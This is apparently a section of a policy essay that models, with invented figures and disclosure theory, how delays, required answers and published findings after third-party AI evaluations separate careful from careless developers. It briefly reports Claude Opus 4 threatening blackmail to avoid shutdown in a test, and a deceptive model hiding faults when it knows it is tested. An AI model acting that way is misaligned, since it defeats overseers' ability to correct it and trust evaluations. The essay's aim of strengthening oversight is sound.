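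The entry on whether a finding could hold back GPT-6 Astra is less certain than the others because the American government's testing framework was still mostly secret, and OpenAI may have accepted conditions that outsiders can't see. The government released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

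All of these cases are also unusually well documented. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 179 adverse findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

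Companies did not necessarily ignore 86 per cent of the findings. A company that retrained its model without announcing it would count as unresponsive. So would one that published a good argument for changing nothing, because the study counted only mitigations. But an observer usually has no evidence of whether a company listens to its testers.

### A delay costing 40

In the earlier two-developer example, both kinds of developer lost the same amount by granting access, so both granted it and observers learned nothing. Suppose now that tests produce adverse findings for 10 per cent of careful developers and 60 per cent of careless ones. A developer has standing worth 20 if observers are sure it is careful, loses 2 by granting access, and gets 0 if it refuses. As before, all the figures are invented.

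If a delay obligation makes each adverse finding cost the developer 40 in lost sales and time, the average cost per test is 4 for the careful developer, which gets adverse findings in one test out of ten, and 24 for the careless one, which gets them in six out of ten.

If observers take access as proof of care, the careful developer nets 20 − 2 − 4 = 14, so it invites the testers in. The careless developer would net 20 − 2 − 24 = −6 by doing the same, so it refuses. Observers are therefore right to treat access as proof.

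The delay must cost enough to deter the careless developer, but not so much that it deters the careful one. Leaving out the cost of any delay, being taken for careful is worth 18. The careless developer stays away if 60 per cent of the delay's cost is more than 18, so the cost must be above 30. The careful one still takes part if 10 per cent of the cost is less than 18, so the cost must be below 180.

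That range is wide, so a regulator could choose a value within it without knowing the true costs very precisely. The distinction still burdens the careful developer, which has to wait one time in ten although it has done nothing careless.

### An answer costing 3

Suppose a required response replaces the delay. Answering each adverse finding properly takes staff time, say 3 per finding, and only the tester sees the answer. If both kinds of developer grant access, observers think each has a one-half chance of being careful, and that belief is worth 10 to the developer. The careful developer nets 10 − 2 − 0.3 = 7.7, and the careless one nets 10 − 2 − 1.8 = 6.2. Both do better than if they had refused, so both grant access, and the required response doesn't help observers tell them apart.

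A required response could only work like a delay if each answer cost more than 30, and no developer spends that much on a written answer. Its value has to come from what the answer says and whether others can check it. Readers could compare some of OpenAI's answers on gpt-oss with its paper, but they couldn't check the internal thresholds it cited for High capability.

Agencies and companies in other fields often give stock answers when they are required to explain themselves. A rule for AI developers would therefore need to require more than a reply. It could make the developer name the evidence behind its explanation and show that evidence at least to the tester, who could then say publicly whether it supports the explanation.

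### Publishing the findings

Suppose instead that the tester publishes every result and the developer has no duty to wait or answer. Out of 100 careful developers, 10 get an adverse finding and 90 get a clean result. Out of 100 careless ones, 60 get an adverse finding and 40 get a clean result. For an observer, an adverse finding lowers the chance that a developer is careful from 50 per cent to 14 per cent (10 out of 70), and a clean result raises it to 69 per cent (90 out of 130).

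Both kinds of developer still grant access, because the careful one now nets about 10.7 on average and the careless one about 5.3, while refusing would get them 0. Observers therefore learn nothing from a developer's decision to let testers in. Outside testing is still informative, because they learn a good deal from what the testers found.

| Arrangement | Careful developer nets | Careless developer nets if it grants access | Who grants access |
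|---|---|---|---|
| Access alone | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Delay costing 40 | 14 | −6 | Only the careful |
| Private answer costing 3 | 7.7 | 6.2 | Both |
| Published findings | 10.7 | 5.3 | Both |

Publication also makes a careless developer more likely to refuse testing, because it has less to gain from a test. Without publication, it grants access as long as observers give a refuser no more than a 40 per cent chance of being careful. Publication lowers that limit to 26 per cent. If observers trust refusers more than that, careless developers are the first to stop inviting testers, and observers who notice this should then trust refusers less.

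### What silence reveals

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out what a buyer should infer when a seller withholds information. In his example, a sealed box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller who understands this states the true number, even when it is low.

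Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them. When the buyer can detect that something is missing, he assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Unlike in Spence's account of schooling, no one needs to send a costly signal here, because observers assume the worst that fits what the developer has said. If this worked for AI, a law requiring publication would hardly be necessary, because developers would publish bad results to avoid the suspicion of having worse ones.

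Grossman's argument depends on conditions that AI testing often doesn't meet. It assumes that buyers can check a seller's statements afterwards for free. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who names his medical school, which a patient can check, and contrasts him with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify the second claim because "best" is too vague. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date is hard to verify for much the same reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

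The buyer also has to know that the seller has something to disclose. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this kind of evaluation. Suppose they have time to test only half of the developers, and observers can't tell which half. Developers with clean results publish them, and those with adverse findings say nothing.

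Suppose that of 100 careful developers, 50 are silent because nobody tested them and 5 because they are hiding an adverse finding. Of 100 careless ones, the figures are 50 and 30. A silent developer then has a 55 in 135 chance of being careful, or 41 per cent. If the adverse findings were public, a developer with one would have only a 5 in 35 chance, or 14 per cent, so such a developer looks much more careful by staying silent.

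New York's amended law could help here, because a large developer will have to state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Once readers know a test took place, they can ask why the results are missing.

Testers can also report how complete a publication is. Milgrom's result assumes in effect that a buyer can verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". METR offered something close to this when it opened its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where the report said otherwise, no company had redacted additional information that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that themselves, but METR saw the redacted text.

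*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes deciding on publication before anyone knows the results. The developer would submit a near-final model at least a week before launch, and the auditor would commit to releasing the results on launch day. A week is too short for a deep test, but the developer couldn't see its scores before deciding whether to make them public.

### What a rebuttal adds, and when it blurs

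Published findings are sometimes wrong. In the example, 10 of the 70 developers with an adverse finding are careful and would like to say so. They can do so in a published rebuttal, but the other 60 can make the same claim.

Suppose that independent experts check each rebuttal and find it convincing for eight of the ten careful developers and 18 of the 60 careless ones, since a careless developer's model can also be tested badly. A convincing rebuttal then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 14 per cent to 31 per cent (8 in 26), while an unconvincing one lowers it to about 5 per cent (2 in 44).

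If nobody can check the rebuttals, all 70 developers can publish equally confident ones, and the chance stays at 14 per cent. Such a rebuttal does harm if readers treat the matter as a dispute between experts and go back to 50 per cent, since they then discard the test result only because the developer disagreed with it.

Anthropic's rebuttal about Claude Fable 5 was fairly good by this standard. Anthropic claimed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and anyone with access to those models and the details of the bypass could test that claim. Sam McCandlish's reply to METR in November was less useful because it left out METR's main complaint about the August report.

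Rebuttals are also voluntary, so the published ones are a biased sample. A developer with a good answer has good reason to publish it, while one without can keep quiet and hope that readers forget. If a response were required, the second developer would have to write something. Readers could then treat a missing or empty answer as evidence that the developer had no good one, much as Grossman's buyer draws a conclusion from an unlabelled box.

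### How a narrow test undoes the delay

The delay in the example deters careless developers only because they do badly in tests. A careless developer can do better by agreeing to a narrower test, without refusing any tester.

Suppose the narrower test produces adverse findings for only 15 per cent of careless developers, while careful ones stay at 10 per cent. The delay still costs 40, but the careless developer now expects to lose only 6. If access still marked it as careful, it would net 20 − 2 − 6 = 12, so it invites the testers in. Once careless developers do this, observers go back to putting the chance of care at one half. The careful developer nets 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 and the careless one nets 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. Both still prefer that to refusing, and access again tells observers nothing. (Observers would learn a little from seeing which launches were late, but this changes the figures by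 less than 0.1.)

Careless developers can profit from imitating careful ones even when the test is stronger than that. If a delay costs 40, imitation is profitable for some of them when their rate of adverse findings is below 45 per cent, and for all of them when it is below 20 per cent.

The published results also lose value. The chance that the developer is careful is now 40 per cent after an adverse finding and 51 per cent after a clean result. An observer who hadn't noticed the change would still put it at 69 per cent after a clean result.

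Narrow tests are common, and most of them probably have innocent causes. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a review by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

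Scope matters as much as time. METR (2025) noted that OpenAI's terms for the gpt-oss review left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The review also did not cover the case where a biology start-up heavily retrained the model and released its own weights for others to use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have given the evaluator no access to a developer's live internal systems.

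Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model's faults could stay hidden if the model is aware it is being tested. Such awareness would lower the careless developer's rate of adverse findings, just as a shorter test would, without anyone at the company intending it.

A longer delay could restore the difference. At 15 per cent, a delay costing between 120 and 180 would keep the careless developer away while the careful one still took part. But that would burden careful developers much more, and a slightly narrower test would remove the difference again. Publishing each test's scope seems more promising. SecureBio's figures are public because it disclosed its testing conditions, so readers can discount a clean result from a four-day test. If a rule also set a minimum scope for any test that counts, a developer could no longer escape the delay by shortening the test.

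The careless developer could also cut its rate from 60 to 15 per cent by finding and repairing its own faults before the testers arrive. Observers still couldn't tell it from a careful developer, but they would have much less reason to worry.

### Acting on immature tests

A delay obligation attaches consequences to tests that their own makers often distrust. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that in July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The institute compared the field to the 1970s studies of chimpanzees and sign language, in which excited researchers read too much into what the animals did. In one well-known test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to make the model blackmail someone and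 had closed off its other options one by one.

If a rule had held back every model that blackmailed someone in a test, which models it held back would have depended mostly on how hard the researchers tried to elicit blackmail. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that test results become less reliable as testing moves from single models to systems of several agents.

The example supports this objection. Suppose the test is so poor that both kinds of developer get adverse findings 35 per cent of the time. A delay costing 40 then costs each of them 14 on average. If both granted access, each would net 10 − 2 − 14 = −6, so neither would grant it, and the rule would end the testing without distinguishing the two kinds of developer.

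This is a strong argument against tying a delay to every adverse finding. It is weaker against tying one to a few kinds of finding that others can reproduce, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, or against requiring a retest after a repair, because someone outside the company would only have to check the repair.

Developers cite these tests in their system cards as evidence that a model is safe, so they should also respond when a result is adverse, even if the test is weak. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has on safety.

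### Fewer invitations and quieter testers

Developers that don't like binding terms can stop inviting testers. In the example, suppose that nobody grants access and observers think no worse of anyone for it. Every developer then gets 10. A careful developer that granted access, and was immediately recognised as careful, would get 18 minus a tenth of the delay's cost. That is 14 if the delay costs 40, so granting access is worthwhile, but only 8 if it costs 100, so the developer refuses too. So when a delay costs more than 80, a situation with no outside testing can persist, even though careful developers would gain from testing if refusal looked bad.

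The worry that binding terms would deter developers from giving access is realistic, because access has lapsed even without such terms. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

A legal duty to accept testing would remove the problem. Granting access would no longer signal anything, because every developer would have to do it, but that is a small loss where access signalled nothing anyway. The published results would still move observers' estimates to 14 or 69 per cent. The delay would then work as an incentive, since a careless developer that cut its rate of adverse findings from 60 to 10 per cent by doing better work would save 20 per test on average.

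Testers may also come under more pressure. If an adverse finding costs a developer 40, the developer has a strong reason to prefer evaluators who seldom report one. A tester that softens its findings has the same effect as a narrower test. Some of this pressure already exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* prompted a discussion of evaluators who worry about losing access if they speak out.

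Money is another source of pressure. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same small group of outside evaluators recurred across developers, and developers funded some of the organisations that helped evaluate their models.

Binding terms would make these problems worse if developers still chose their own testers. The natural remedy is to have a public body assign the tester, or to spread the funding so that no single company can withdraw enough to matter. Because so few organisations are qualified, many evaluators will still know people at the companies they test. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Publishing the tester's methods and results offers some protection,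 because other experts can then check whether the tester was too lenient.

### Promises that can be withdrawn

A developer could voluntarily promise to delay after a bad result. But if it can cancel the promise when that result arrives, it avoids the loss of 40 from the delay and suffers only the embarrassment of cancelling, say a loss of 5. The careful developer then expects to lose 0.5 and the careless one 3. If both grant access, they net 7.5 and 5 respectively, so both make the promise, and observers can't use it to tell them apart.

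Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause shows that a developer can break a promise, even one it probably meant when it made it. In the example, the penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed 30 before the promise helps tell developers apart. Bad press alone may not be a large enough penalty when a rival is about to launch.

Timing, like fines, can discourage a company from breaking a promise. A company that may rewrite its policy at any time could still sign an agreement with the tester, for one model and one test, not to change the terms after the test begins. The tester could publish any breach. The company could then leave the arrangement only between models, before it knew the next result, so leaving would look like a policy decision rather than an escape from a bad finding.

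### Binding the answer but not the wait

Much of the case against requiring a delay doesn't apply to requiring developers to answer findings before launch. A careful developer in the example expects to spend only 0.3 on answering, so it has little reason to stop inviting testers. A poor test does limited damage, because the developer can explain in its answer why the test was poor. The tester also doesn't have to decide whether a product should go on sale.

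The duty would still delay a launch while the developer writes its answer, which should take a few days for most findings. OpenAI published its answers on gpt-oss on release day, and giving reasons for the eight refusals it left unexplained would have taken only a little more work.

The duty is weakest when a developer is determined to say nothing of substance. Casper and his colleagues at the Belfer Center recommend formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up, which would let someone check later whether the developer did what it said it would. A legislature could also impose the delay only when a developer gives no answer, or when the tester rejects its answer to a severe and reproducible finding. Careful developers would rarely have to wait under this rule, and even a careless developer could avoid the delay by fixing the fault.

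Developers are also more likely to keep a voluntary promise to answer findings than one to delay a release, because breaking a promise to delay may save them months of sales, while breaking a promise to answer saves only some staff time. Everyone can also see on launch day if the answer is missing.
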